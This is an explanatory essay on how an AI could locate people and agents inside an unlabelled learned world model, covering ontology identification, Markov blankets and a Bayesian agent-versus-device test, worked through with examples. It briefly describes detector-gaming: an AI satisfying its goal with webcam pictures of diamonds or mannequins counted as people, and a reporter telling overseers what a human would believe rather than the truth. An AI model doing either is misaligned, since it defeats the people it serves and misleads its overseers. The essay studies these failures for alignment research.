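# Recognizing humans and agents inside a learned world model

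## Why an AI must find people in an unlabelled model

A world model is the part of an AI system that predicts what the system will observe next, including the effects of the system's own actions. Engineers rarely write one by hand. Usually a neural network learns it from recordings by adjusting its internal numbers until its predictions are accurate, and nobody specifies what any of those numbers should represent. A household robot trained this way might predict very well where the people in a kitchen will walk. If its designers also want it to look after those people, the design must include a way to identify the numbers that represent them. This problem belongs to AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, and especially to agent foundations, the part of alignment that tries to define mathematically what an agent is. Astrobiologists face a similar problem when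 they must decide from faint, indirect evidence whether something on another planet is alive.

### What a learned model stores

*Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (Kim, 2026) describes a model that works from a history *h* of observations and past actions, because an AI never sees the whole world. The model compresses that history into a latent state, *z* = φ(*h*), and learns the probability of the next latent state given the present one and an action, *p*(*z*′ | *z*, *a*). The state is latent, or hidden, because it is a list of internal numbers that does not appear in the camera feed. The information it keeps depends on what its designers built it for. A state that works well for steering can omit details needed to reconstruct the image, and a state that predicts well can lack distinctions needed to choose actions. A warehouse robot's model might therefore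 represent a walking person and a rolling trolley as the same kind of obstacle, with no separate representation of the person to find.

Suppose, though, that the information is there. Zarncke (2025), in *Unsupervised Agent Discovery*, starts from data recorded in a simulated town such as Smallville, whose residents are characters run by a language model. With labelled columns, anyone can usually tell what the residents are up to. Without labels the same file is a grid of numbers. An invented five-minute log might look like this:

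| Minute | v1 | v2 | v3 | v4 | v5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7 | 1 | 18 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 7 | 2 | 18 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 3 | 19 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 7 | 4 | 20 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 20 | 0 |

In this log, v1 is a woman's position along the high street, v2 is a bench's position, v3 is her dog's position, v4 is the temperature in the café and v5 is the state of the café's heater. These labels did not come from the numbers in the log, but with them a reader can see that the woman is walking with her dog a step behind, while a thermostat turns the heater off once the room reaches 19 degrees.

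People are usually harder to find in a learned model than in this file, which gives each thing its own column. Instead of v1 and v3, the model could store (v1 + v3)/√2 and (v1 − v3)/√2, which are roughly how far the pair has got and how big the gap between them is. No information would be lost and the predictions would be just as good, but no single number would represent the woman.

*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) proves how far this mixing can go for one training method. LeJEPA trains a network to give similar internal codes to related views, such as successive video frames, while keeping the codes spread out in a round, bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud. If the world's true variables *z* are independent Gaussians that drift in a simple linear way, the optimal network stores *Qz*, where *Q* is an unknown rotation or reflection. Rotating or reflecting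 a round cloud leaves its shape unchanged, so no statistic of the codes can reveal *Q*. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that has to slide a cup to the left without moving a knife. If one number in the code mixes the two positions, a correction meant for the cup can also shift the knife.

They also proved that if each true variable affects a different set of observed quantities, and a technical condition rules out exact cancellations, then picking the rotation with the sparsest pattern of effects recovers every variable separately, up to an unknown order and sign. This is a strong result, but the recovered variables still have no labels. Nor would a person be a single variable, since a person has a position, a posture, a voice and plans. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) describes a weaker guarantee for *unmixing*,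 under which learned variables match true ones only block by block. A person, if the model has one, is presumably one of these blocks or a pattern spread over several.

### Ontology identification

A model's ontology is the set of things and properties it uses to describe the world. Ontology identification is the task of finding which parts of a learned model correspond to things we name, such as people. *Ontology identification problem*, an article from Arbital's website of alignment explainers, illustrates the task with the deliberately simple goal of making as much diamond as possible. Diamond can be defined precisely as carbon atoms each bonded to four others. Suppose the AI's predictor can be any program that forecasts its webcam feed well. We know what the program's outputs mean because they have to match the webcam's bits, but we have no general rule for counting diamonds from the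 program's internals, even if they include a perfect atom-by-atom simulation. Asking the AI to make diamonds appear on its webcam doesn't help, because it can hold up pictures of them.

People are harder to identify than diamonds because they have no definition as simple as carbon atoms each bonded to four others. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, consider a predictor that works in terms of low-level physics and ask how to read off the number of people in a room. Each extra layer of description between the predictor's terms and ours (fields, atoms, molecules, solid bodies) can make the translation longer. They also imagine a model that forecasts society from alien principles about how ideas spread, without referring to what any individual believes or prefers. They worry most about a mismatch too messy to describe as higher-level or lower-level.

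A commenter on the Arbital page objected that the puzzle comes from writing the goal by hand in the AI's internal vocabulary. If an AI learns from its perceptions what "programmer" means, the same learning can keep the word referring to programmers when the AI's model of physics changes. This seems right about hand-written definitions, but the AI's goal might not use the learned meaning. The commenter also granted that getting an AI to care about things in the real world is a problem.

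### Thing, agent, human

The phrase "detecting people" conflates three questions. Is this a distinct thing, separable from its surroundings? Is it an agent, a system whose behaviour is well described as pursuing a goal? Is it a human? Labelling the data can mean assuming the answers. As Zarncke points out, naming a column "player1_position" assumes that there is a player and that the column belongs to it.

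*A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) argues for testing any theory of concepts on a fixed list of examples, as programmers run the same tests on each new version of their code. Eight examples are enough to distinguish the three questions.

| Case | Distinct thing? | Agent? | Human? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling stone | Yes | No | No |
| Thermostat | Yes | Disputed | No |
| Chess program | Unclear: it can run on any computer, or several | Yes, within the game | No |
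| Dog | Yes | Yes | No |
| Company | Blurred: staff and offices come and go | Arguably | No, though humans make it up |
| Mannequin | Yes | No | No, but shaped like one |
| Person on a video call | Yes, but it isn't the screen | Yes | Yes, somewhere else |
| Person asleep | Yes | Not visibly, for now | Yes |

A design that looks for agents first and then for humans among them may exclude a person at the first step while she sleeps, which is about eight hours a day. It is also hard to draw the boundary between an agent and its surroundings. *Embedded Agency* (2019) contrasts someone playing a video game, who has a screen for input and a controller for output, with an agent that lives inside the world it acts on, which has no well-defined input and output channels and is made of the same kind of parts as everything around it.

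Whether something is a human, or near enough to one, is partly a question of values. In Arbital's example, we could know every fact about a chimpanzee's brain regions and abilities and still have to decide whether it is a "person" in the sense we care about. Somebody has to make that decision before a detector can apply it. An AI must also distinguish an individual from its kind, which is why the list in *A Test Suite for Concepts* includes both dogs in general and one particular dog, Fido. For example, a robot that must bring Ann her medicine has to find Ann, not just any human.

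### From detection to care

Why should an AI need to recognize people at all? The essay *Metal Detector for Aliveness* argues the point for living things in general, and stretches "living" far enough to take in paintings and temples. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To protect or honour something, an agent must be able to detect it.
2. A machine that cares for living things would be protecting or honouring them.
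3. So such a machine must be able to detect living things.
4. The ability also helps anyone who wants to do harm, but it helps protectors more.
5. So on balance machines should have it.

The essay claims that detection is necessary for care but not sufficient. It supports steps 1 and 4 with the example of a field of flowers. A robot can destroy the flowers by flattening the whole field, without telling a flower from a blade of grass, but to preserve them it has to know which plants are flowers.

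The asymmetry is smaller than this suggests. A fence around the field protects the flowers without detecting them. The robot needs to detect them when it has other work to do in the same field, such as mowing. This is the usual case, because people build AI systems to do work. Step 4 is weaker. According to the essay, if humans could no longer detect one another, more love than killing would disappear. But humans already care about each other, so the thought experiment is little evidence about a machine that may not care about anyone.

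A commenter rejected step 1 outright, on the grounds that most humans, now and in the past, have minded, protected and honoured things that they imagine or infer. On this view, minding and honouring are attitudes and need no contact with their object. A reply in the thread held that none of this contradicts the essay's core claim, but that dismisses the objection too quickly if "detect" means what the title suggests, picking up a signal through a camera or a microphone. *The Pointers Problem*, an essay on what human values are about, has two examples that support the commenter, because a better sensor would not help in either. People value the happiness of strangers they will never meet, and someone might want ghosts to be actually happy, not just apparently so, although there are no ghosts.

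*The Pointers Problem* concludes that human values are functions of latent variables, which a mind infers, rather than of raw sense data. To care about strangers, an AI needs something in its world model that represents them. For the caring to do them any good, that representation must also correspond to real people and change with new evidence about them, which rules out ghosts. Step 1 should therefore be revised to say that an AI can reliably benefit people only if its goals attach to the parts of its world model that represent people, seen or unseen. A good camera-based detector would have met the original premise but does not meet this one.

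### Who does the recognizing

Engineers who inspect a model might find the people in it, and so might the machinery inside the AI that scores outcomes and picks actions. If one finds them, the other may still fail to.

Christiano and colleagues study the engineers' side of this problem. They add a "reporter" to the predictor, an extra output that answers questions such as whether a diamond is still in the room, and train it on cases where humans are sure of the answer. A reporter could pass that training either by translating the predictor's own variables into human terms or by working out what a human watching the video would believe. These two kinds of reporter give different answers when the video is misleading, for example when someone has looped old footage of a person at a desk.

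Even an honest reporter affects what the AI pursues only if designers build its answers into the goal, and a goal may depend on some person-like variable that no engineer has located. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) shows in small experiments that being able to read a model's state does not ensure that a planner can use the model well. In one experiment, a planner had to swing up a pole hinged to a simulated cart. It received the exact current state, with noise added only to its predictions of what came next. Probes, which are small classifiers or regressors that read a property from a model's internal numbers, recovered the state perfectly throughout, but the planner's score fell as its predictions got worse.

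In another experiment, researchers removed the parts of a trained TD-MPC2 system that estimate reward and propose actions, then planned with its world model alone. For versions trained from images on the pendulum and cart tasks, the score dropped sharply, so part of the system's competence came from outside the world model's predictions. These are toy tasks with a handful of variables. Still, an engineer who finds a clean "person here" signal knows only that the model currently encodes people. The engineer must still find out whether the model correctly predicts what an action will do to them, and whether the parts that choose actions use the signal.

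### Agents as things worth predicting by their goals

Either party needs some standard for calling a thing an agent. A common starting point is the intentional stance, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's name for predicting a system by treating it as having beliefs and desires. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* gives the example of a rock sliding down a slope, where the laws of motion are enough to predict what happens and attributing desires to the rock adds nothing. One could in principle predict a chess program's moves by reading its code, but an opponent does better to ask what a player who knows the rules and wants to win would do. According to *The Intentional Stance*, a philosophy course page from Lancaster University, what matters is whether treating the program as though it had beliefs yields good predictions, not whether it really has them.

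The thermostat is a problem for this test. One can say that it closed the switch because it perceived that the room was below 65 degrees, wanted it to be 65, and thought that closing the switch would get it there. Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, answers with a unity condition. Many different sights and smells prompt an animal to seek food in many ways. Saying that the animal is after food shows what those episodes have in common, which no physiological description is likely to do. The thermostat fails this condition because one simple mechanism accounts for everything it does.

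### Weighing the evidence, and two ways to be wrong

Evidence about people is rarely conclusive, but an AI can weigh it with Bayes' rule. After seeing some evidence, the odds of one hypothesis against another equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second.

Suppose a cleaning robot works in a clothes shop after closing time, where the odds that a human-shaped figure is a person rather than a mannequin are 1 to 99. Within a minute, a person visibly shifts 90% of the time, and a mannequin seems to 1% of the time because of a draught or a reflection. If the robot sees a figure shift, the likelihood ratio is 90 and the new odds are 90 to 99, a probability of about 48%. If the figure stays still, the ratio is 0.10/0.99 and the odds fall to about 1 to 980. Someone who may be asleep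 is nearly as likely to stay still as a mannequin, so the ratio is close to 1 and the robot learns almost nothing from a minute of stillness.

A false positive means reporting a human where there is none, as when the robot mistakes a mannequin for a person. A false negative means failing to report a human who is there, such as a shop assistant asleep in a chair. How much evidence the robot should require depends on how bad each mistake is. If running into a person is 1,000 times as bad as stopping for a mannequin, the robot should stop whenever the odds of a person are better than 1 to 1,000. It should therefore stop for the motionless figure, where the odds are 1 to 980.

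Zarncke holds that missing an agent is more dangerous than detecting one that isn't there. That is probably the right bias for a detector used only to monitor or to stop actions. It is less safe once the detector's output becomes a goal. Like the diamond-maker with its pictures, an AI that tries to bring about as many contented people as its detector will count may find it much easier to satisfy the detector with mannequins than with people.

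## Drawing a boundary around a candidate agent

Before an AI can judge whether something in its world model is an agent, it has to decide which variables belong to that thing. Many researchers draw the line with a Markov blanket, a statistical tool that the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced in 1988. Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022) explain it with a house alarm in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*. A burglar, a cat or a power surge can set off the alarm, and a neighbour called John phones if he hears it. John has tinnitus, so he sometimes phones when the alarm is silent. Once we know whether the alarm is sounding and how bad his tinnitus is, nothing else, such as news of a burglar, helps us predict whether he will phone. The alarm and the tinnitus are therefore the Markov blanket of John's call.

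A variable's Markov blanket consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. The blanket includes these other causes because they are alternative explanations for the effects. For example, if an alarm can be set off by a burglar or a power surge, and it is sounding, learning that there was a power surge makes a burglar less likely.

To put a blanket around an agent, researchers divide all the variables into four groups:

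| Group | In a thermostat | In a person |
|---|---|---|
| Sensory (*S*) | Thermometer reading | Signals from the eyes and ears |
| Active (*A*) | Signal to the heater | Muscle movements |
| Internal (*I*) | State of the switch | Brain activity |
| External (*E*) | Room temperature | Everything else |

The sensory and active variables together are a blanket if

*p*(*I*, *E* | *S*, *A*) = *p*(*I* | *S*, *A*) × *p*(*E* | *S*, *A*).

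Once you know the sensory and active variables, learning more about the inside gives you no new information about the outside, and vice versa. The two sides can still affect each other, but only through the blanket, as when someone sees a cup and picks it up.

### Finding boundaries in raw data

Zarncke's Unsupervised Agent Discovery uses this condition to look for agents in a recording whose columns have no labels. With a diagram of what causes what, one could simply read off the blankets. A recording comes with no such diagram, so the program has to test for them statistically:

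1. It filters the variables for activity, dropping those that hardly change.
2. It sorts the rest into *N* clusters by mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another.
3. It tests each cluster for the blanket condition. Given the cluster's variables now, its next internal state and the next state of the outside should share no more than a small amount of information, ε.
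4. If the tests fail, it reduces *N*, which merges clusters, and goes back to step 2.
5. It classifies each cluster's variables as sensory, active or internal, and everything else as external.

A thermostat shows how the tolerance ε works. Suppose someone has unplugged the heater, so the thermostat can sense the room but not change it, and the thermometer now reads "cold". A minute later the room is cold 90% of the time and the switch is closed 90% of the time. With a perfect blanket these would be independent, and both would hold 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time. But a little air gets through the casing and affects the switch directly:

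| One minute later | Perfect blanket | Leaky casing |
|---|---|---|
| Room cold, switch closed | 0.810 | 0.819 |
| Room cold, switch open | 0.090 | 0.081 |
| Room warm, switch closed | 0.090 | 0.081 |
| Room warm, switch open | 0.010 | 0.019 |

The leak is the sum of four terms, each a leaky frequency multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of its ratio to the perfect one. The total is about 0.006 bits, so the thermostat passes if ε is 0.01 and fails if ε is 0.001. If the pattern is the mirror image when the thermometer reads "warm", and both readings are equally common, then the switch and the room would share 0.36 bits if the program left the thermometer out of the cluster, about 60 times as much. That cluster would correctly fail the test because part of its boundary is missing.

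These are exact frequencies, which a real recording can only approximate. With 100 "cold" readings, even a perfect thermostat would appear to leak about 0.007 bits on average, purely by chance. Zarncke found that the program needs many samples even for simple agents.

Zarncke tried the program on recordings of simple simulated controllers in a shared environment. When agents shared resources or otherwise interacted, the program quickly merged them into one. Zarncke attributes this to a strict blanket requiring causal independence, which such agents lack. But a blanket does allow agents to influence each other through their senses and actions. Step 2 is probably part of the problem, because it groups correlated variables regardless of what connects them. The program might also treat two people carrying a table as one agent.

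The program also counted separate solar panels as a single agent when they responded to sunlight in exactly the same way. Zarncke came to think that this made sense. But for a program meant to detect people, it would be a serious mistake to count several people as one because they were marching in step.

The program put variables in the wrong group when they rarely changed. Zarncke rewrote the controllers to avoid rare changes, so the program succeeded partly because the data suited it. If a person sleeps through most of a recording, step 1 could leave many of her variables out of her group.

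Zarncke says that the method cannot yet find agents in real-world data. If the recording omits a common cause of several variables, the method can draw boundaries in the wrong place, and nobody can record everything inside a human. The number of possible groupings also grows very fast with the number of variables. Zarncke replies that people pick out agents fairly well, so an efficient method must exist. But people can also prod a thing to see how it reacts, which is impossible for a program with a fixed recording.

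A learned world model adds another difficulty, because the program only groups the columns it is given. If each column mixes a woman's position with her dog's, no grouping of the columns will separate the two, so an earlier step has to unmix the variables.

Zarncke also proposes measures that the program does not yet include. An internal variable would count as memory if adding its past values to the agent's other variables improved predictions of the agent's next internal state. If one agent's memory helped to predict another agent's actions, that would be evidence that the first agent models the second. Even these measures need care, because a variable that merely changes slowly can look like memory.

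### A blanket in a simulated soup

Much of the interest in blankets as the boundaries of living things goes back to the neuroscientist Karl Friston. His *Life as we know it* (2013) simulated a "primordial soup" of 128 particles, each with a position and three numbers for its chemical state. Nearby particles affected each other's chemistry, and they attracted each other if their chemistry was synchronized and repelled each other otherwise. Friston also prevented a randomly chosen third of the particles from influencing the chemistry of others. For most settings, the soup settled into a jostling clump after about 1,000 simulated seconds.

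Friston then looked for a boundary inside the clump. A matrix *A* recorded which particles had been close enough to influence which others during the last 256 seconds of a 2,048-second run. From it Friston calculated

*B* = *A* + *A*ᵀ + *A*ᵀ*A*,

where the three terms pick out a particle's effects, its causes and the other causes of its effects. The main eigenvector of *B* gives each particle a score for how strongly it belongs to the most interconnected cluster. Friston took the eight highest scorers as the internal particles and used *B* to find their blanket. Blanket particles that the outside influenced were sensory, and the rest were active. The internal particles lay close together, with the active ones around them and the sensory ones further out, rather like a cell whose internal skeleton supports its membrane.

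Friston tested this structure in two ways. The first test was whether the chemistry of the internal particles could predict how the external ones moved. Friston also ran the analysis with the external movements reversed in time, which destroys any real link. The internal chemistry predicted the movements of five of the 82 external particles better than it predicted any in the reversed data, which would happen by chance about once in 2,000 tries. In the second test, Friston stopped one group of particles at a time from influencing its neighbours' chemistry. When the active particles lost this influence, the soup expelled them and the sensory particles moved into the interior. When the internal particles lost it, they scattered out through their own blanket.

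The cluster held together and carried information about its surroundings, but it is less clear whether the analysis discovered its boundary. As Bruineberg and colleagues point out, Friston chose the number eight, and counted chemical influences but not the physical forces that were also in the simulation. A different threshold for counting two particles as connected would have produced a different matrix. Because the particles interact only at short range, the neighbours of any tight group will tend to surround it. The membrane-like shape is therefore weak evidence that the method can find boundaries nobody has built in.

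### Boundaries that move

People constantly replace the matter they are made of, so a fixed list of particles cannot mark a person's boundary for long. In 2013 Friston wrote that a candle flame could not have a Markov blanket, because the flow of gas destroys any pattern of molecules almost at once. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (Beck and Ramstead, 2025) avoids this problem by letting the matter that forms the boundary change over time.

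Their algorithm labels each small element of a system as environment, boundary or inside at every moment. For each label, a few summary variables describe the behaviour of all the elements that currently have it. The inside and the environment can influence each other only through the boundary, and an element must be labelled boundary for some time before it can change from one to the other. The algorithm alternates between estimating the labels and fitting the summary variables until both stop changing.

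Letting blankets move greatly increases the number of candidates. Even a single element at a single instant has a blanket, made up of its neighbours just before, just after and on either side. Beck and Ramstead therefore apply Occam's razor, preferring the labels that give the simplest good description of the whole system.

They tried the algorithm on a burning fuse. In the best-scoring solutions, the "inside" label travelled along the fuse with the flame and disappeared when the flame went out. Some lower-scoring runs picked out the burnt stretch behind the flame instead. They also tried it on a simulated Newton's cradle, the desk toy in which a ball swings into one end of a row and another flies out at the far end. An older method with fixed blankets always chose the middle ball as the object. The new one usually chose whichever balls were moving, so the object vanished on one side and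 reappeared on the other.

That matches how people see the toy, but it shows that the algorithm follows a role rather than a particular ball. In a simulated cell, the algorithm gave the membrane one label when it first formed and another after it had grown whip-like arms. It might likewise label the same person as one object while walking and another while asleep. Beck and Ramstead also warn that this version is unreliable for prediction, because it treats the dynamics as linear and loses track of the labels once observations stop. A robot needs such predictions to plan around people who may be out of view.

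Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, had already raised the problem of identity over time. In the Game of Life, a simple simulated universe on a grid, small patterns called gliders move across the grid. A method that looks for structures one moment at a time can detect two gliders before they collide, but it cannot determine which of them, if either, is the glider that comes out. Biehl finds the same problem in Friston's blankets. A robot that brings Ann her medicine would face it whenever Ann brushed past someone in a corridor, because it would need to tell which of the two people was still Ann.

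Biehl's alternative judges a whole stretch of space and time at once. A pattern counts as an entity if every part of it makes every other part more probable, as half a living organism makes the other half likely. This removes the need to match up separate moments. However, the calculation is infeasible for large systems without heavy approximation, and soap bubbles also count as entities under this definition.

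### Leaks, and two meanings of "blanket"

A common objection is that no real boundary is perfect. Sound goes through walls, and a fever changes how someone thinks without first passing through the eyes or ears. Zarncke's tolerance is one reply. *One person's modus ponens* (2022) offers a similar one, a "blanket index" that is zero for a strict blanket and grows as the coupling between inside and outside gets denser. It also reports that the probability of finding such a soft blanket between two parts approaches 1 as systems gain more variables. This answers the worry that interesting systems have no blankets. But if almost any part of a large system has a soft blanket, finding one is weak evidence that the part is a person.

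There is also a mathematical problem. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, show that Friston's publications use two different conditions, neither of which implies the other. The first is that nothing outside directly changes the inside or the active variables, and nothing inside directly changes the outside or the sensory variables. The second is that, in the long run, the inside and outside are statistically independent at any moment, given the state of the boundary at that moment.

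In one of their examples, which has a single variable of each kind, the inside and outside never act on each other directly. But they still have a correlation of about 0.15 across moments when the boundary is in exactly the same state, which is 0.017 bits, or nearly three times the thermostat's leak. This is because the boundary's past states influenced both sides, and its present state doesn't contain all the information about those past states.

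Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020), in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, accept that the conditions are independent and reply that the theory applies only where both hold. Beck and Ramstead define the blanket over the boundary's whole history instead of at a single moment. Their definition looks like the better choice for an AI, which must handle systems that never settle into a long-run pattern, but it takes more data to test.

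An AI that has found a boundary can't assume that whatever is inside has accurate beliefs. According to Friston's free energy principle, anything with a blanket will behave as if its inside were inferring what lies outside. In the same critique, Biehl and colleagues prove by counterexample that the 2013 argument for this fails, even for systems that meet both conditions. Where the mathematics does hold, the "beliefs" it assigns to the inside can be arbitrarily far from the correct ones. Friston and colleagues treat this gap as the difference between exact and approximate inference, which may rescue the theory but doesn't guarantee that the beliefs are accurate.

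### A boundary in the model or in the world

Bruineberg and colleagues distinguish "Pearl blankets", which are features of a statistical model, from "Friston blankets", which are supposed to be real boundaries between organisms and their surroundings. They argue that nobody can infer the second from the first by mathematics alone.

Their main example is the knee-jerk reflex. A doctor's hammer and a command from the patient's brain can each make the same spinal neurons fire, and the leg kicks. If we treat the brain's command as internal, the hammer is part of the patient's boundary, because a blanket includes the other causes of an internal state's effects.

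Where the blanket falls depends on how much detail the modeller includes. We can add that the hammer strikes a tendon, which stretches a muscle, which sends a signal to the spine, but a finer model always has a still closer cause, until the boundary has shrunk to the last synapse. Beck and Ramstead largely accept that the boundary depends on the model. For them, a good label helps to predict and compress what we observe, and it need not have any deeper significance. *The emperor has no blanket!* (2022), a commentary on the debate, is harsher, and argues that Friston blankets would not achieve what their proponents want even if we accepted them.

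An AI's designers are already looking for people inside a model, so it matters less to them that a blanket is a feature of a model. But the blanket also depends on how detailed the model is, which is a practical problem. If a care robot learns a new world model with coarser variables, the boundary it draws around a patient might now include its own gripper, which can move the patient's leg just as the patient can.

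### Things with blankets that are not agents

A good boundary may still have no agent inside it. *The Markov blankets of life* (Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues, 2018) argues that every living system has a blanket, and that blankets nest inside one another from cells up to whole organisms. A search for blankets in a person could therefore find the liver instead of the whole person. Nonliving systems can have blankets too. Bruineberg and colleagues mention work that applies Friston's framework to systems few people would say can think, including the Earth's climate, chemical reactions and the Watt governor, a pair of spinning weights that regulates the speed of a steam engine.

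Friston saw the problem in 2013 and suggested that living things might stand out because their blankets have unusually low entropy, meaning they stay within a narrow range of states. But he admits that a petrified stone has low entropy too. He also suggested that living things keep moving through a limited set of states and returning to them, which excludes the stone but not obviously a pendulum clock. Beck and Ramstead's preference for simple descriptions reduces the number of candidates without favouring agents, since a flame can simplify the description of a fuse just as a person can simplify the description of a kitchen. An AI has to look at what the person and the flame do to tell them apart.

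## Judging from behaviour whether something is an agent

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) gives a method for calculating whether recorded behaviour is better described as the work of a device or an agent. A device follows a direct rule from inputs to outputs, much as a flame travels along a fuse because each stretch lights the next. An agent tries to get as much of something as it can, like a person crossing a kitchen who walks round a chair that someone has just moved and still reaches the door. An observer applies both descriptions to the same behaviour, and the one that predicts it better gains probability.

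They introduce the idea with three of Dennett's examples. The laws of motion explain a falling stone better, as they do the rock on the slope, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why the stone follows a parabola. The thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating when the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. For a game-playing computer, they use the policy network of the Go program AlphaGo. The network proposes a move for any position without looking ahead, so it is as purely reactive as a thermostat. But a mechanical description of it would consist mostly of a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short.

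Not everyone would accept that verdict on AlphaGo. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* that behaviour can mislead in both directions, since a mimic can pass for an agent and the best poker player can lose because of bad cards. They require an agent's own activity to change the rule by which it turns inputs into outputs. A trained network with frozen weights would presumably fail this test. But the test concerns a system's internal workings, and a robot that meets a stranger must judge mostly from what the stranger does.

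### The test

Orseau and colleagues consider a system that receives an input *x* and gives an output *y* at every time step. The test has three parts:

1. **Devices.** Each possible device *d* is a rule that gives a probability for every output after any history. It has a prior weight *w*(*d*), and the weights add up to 1. The probability of the whole record under the device description is the weighted average *D* = Σ *w*(*d*) × *d*(*y* | *x*).
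2. **Agents.** Each possible utility function *u* has a weight *w*(*u*). The observer works out which actions are best for *u* in the known environment. An agent with that goal takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and makes a mistake with probability ε. Averaging over all values of ε from 0 to 1 gives π(*y* | *x*, *u*), and averaging over goals gives *G* = Σ *w*(*u*) × π(*y* | *x*, *u*).
3. **Comparison.** With equal prior odds on the two descriptions, Bayes' rule gives

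*P*(agent | *x*, *y*) = *G* / (*G* + *D*).

If *n* of an agent's *T* moves were best moves, averaging (1 − ε)ⁿ ε^(*T* − *n*) over ε gives 1 / [(*T* + 1) × *C*(*T*, *n*)], where *C*(*T*, *n*) is the number of ways to choose *n* moves out of *T*. Each best move also multiplies the result by one over the number of equally good actions, and each mistake multiplies it by one over the number of bad ones.

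They tried this in a simulated grid, where a yellow triangle moves up, down, left or right among walls and four coloured balloons. Each balloon is a possible goal, with a weight of 1/4. A device responds only to its last move and the kind of cell in front of it. There are 24 such combinations, which allow about 280 trillion possible rules before allowing for errors.

### Ten moves to a balloon

Suppose the triangle crosses an open floor, going five cells up and then five to the right, and arrives at a balloon. If a context has come up *m* times before and the triangle made a certain move in *k* of them, the device description gives that move a probability of (*k* + 1)/(*m* + 4). The formulas don't specify how to treat the first move, which has no last move before it, so here it gets its own context, with all four directions equally likely.

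For an agent that wants this balloon and has made no mistakes so far, the probability that move *t* is a best move is *t*/(*t* + 1). Up and right are equally good during the first five moves, so this probability is split between them.

| Move | Probability for a device | Probability for an agent that wants this balloon |
|---|---|---|
| 1, up | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 2, up | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| 3, up | 2/5 | 3/8 |
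| 4, up | 3/6 | 2/5 |
| 5, up | 4/7 | 5/12 |
| 6, right | 1/8 | 6/7 |
| 7, right | 1/4 | 7/8 |
| 8, right | 2/5 | 8/9 |
| 9, right | 3/6 | 9/10 |
| 10, right | 4/7 | 10/11 |
| **Product** | **1/39,200** | **1/352** |

Multiplying 1/352 by the balloon's weight of 1/4 gives 1/1,408, or about 0.00071, compared with about 0.000026 for the device. The probability that the triangle is an agent is therefore 0.00071/(0.00071 + 0.000026), or about 0.97. Including the other three balloons could only raise this probability.

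If the first move instead counts as following an earlier upward move, the device's likelihood rises to 1/17,640 and the probability of an agent falls to 0.93. The table also treats the balloon's cell as empty. If the last move gets its own context because the triangle is facing a balloon, the probability of an agent is 0.98.

Most of the evidence comes from the triangle's right turn at move 6. After five moves up, the device description is favoured by about 5.5 to 1, because going straight is easy to learn as a habit. Nothing in front of the triangle changes before move 6, so under the device description the chance of a right turn is only one in eight. For an agent level with its balloon, turning right is the only sensible move.

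### What the grid experiments found

Orseau and colleagues scored several paths by the negative natural logarithm of their likelihood, so a lower score means a better description of the path. A difference of 1 between two scores changes the odds by a factor of about 2.7.

| Path | Device score | Agent score |
|---|---|---|
| Circles, for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| A turn at every wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
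| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, where 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Random moves, for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The direct route to the magenta balloon favours an agent by about 940 to 1. The wasteful route to the blue one favours an agent by nearly 100,000 to 1, because that balloon is so hard to reach by accident. This tolerance for mistakes matters if the test is to work on people, but it has limits. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that consistent failure may reflect a lack of ability rather than the lack of a goal. Someone relearning to walk after a stroke might fail in this way.

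The wall-follower's score is weaker evidence that it is a device than it seems, because avoiding walls was not one of the four goals in the test. Orseau and colleagues argue that we don't need to say it wants to avoid walls, since the rule "turn right when there is a wall in front" is enough. They may be right, but the test never compared those two descriptions. It showed only that seeking balloons was a poor description of the triangle's behaviour. A person could look like a device to a robot for the same reason, if the person's aims were missing from the robot's list.

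The test gives a 92% probability that the random path came from a device. But a fair four-sided die would score 138.6, which is better than either description, so the 92% means only that the device description fit the path less badly than the agent description did.

People also change their minds. In one run the triangle headed for one balloon but turned towards the green one before reaching it. An agent with a fixed goal scored 92.1, much worse than the device's 64.5. Orseau and colleagues then allowed the agent to switch goals at step *t* with probability 1/(*t* + 1), and its score improved to 30.3. For the same path, the odds went from about a trillion to 1 in favour of a device to about 700 trillion to 1 in favour of an agent. If the agent never switches, allowing it to do so adds at most ln(*t* + 1) to its score, about 4.6 after 100 steps. Each switch also adds to the score, so a system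 still has to change its goals rarely to count as an agent.

*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) uses a similar ratio without a fixed list of goals. A policy is a rule for what to do in every state. The ratio is the probability of getting a policy by drawing a random reward function and solving for a near-optimal policy, divided by the probability of drawing that policy at random. Xu and Rivera estimated such ratios by training classifiers on 10,000 small random worlds, each with ten states and four actions. The most useful clue was how often a policy stayed put. Goal-directed policies seldom did, so a person reading in a chair would score poorly on this measure.

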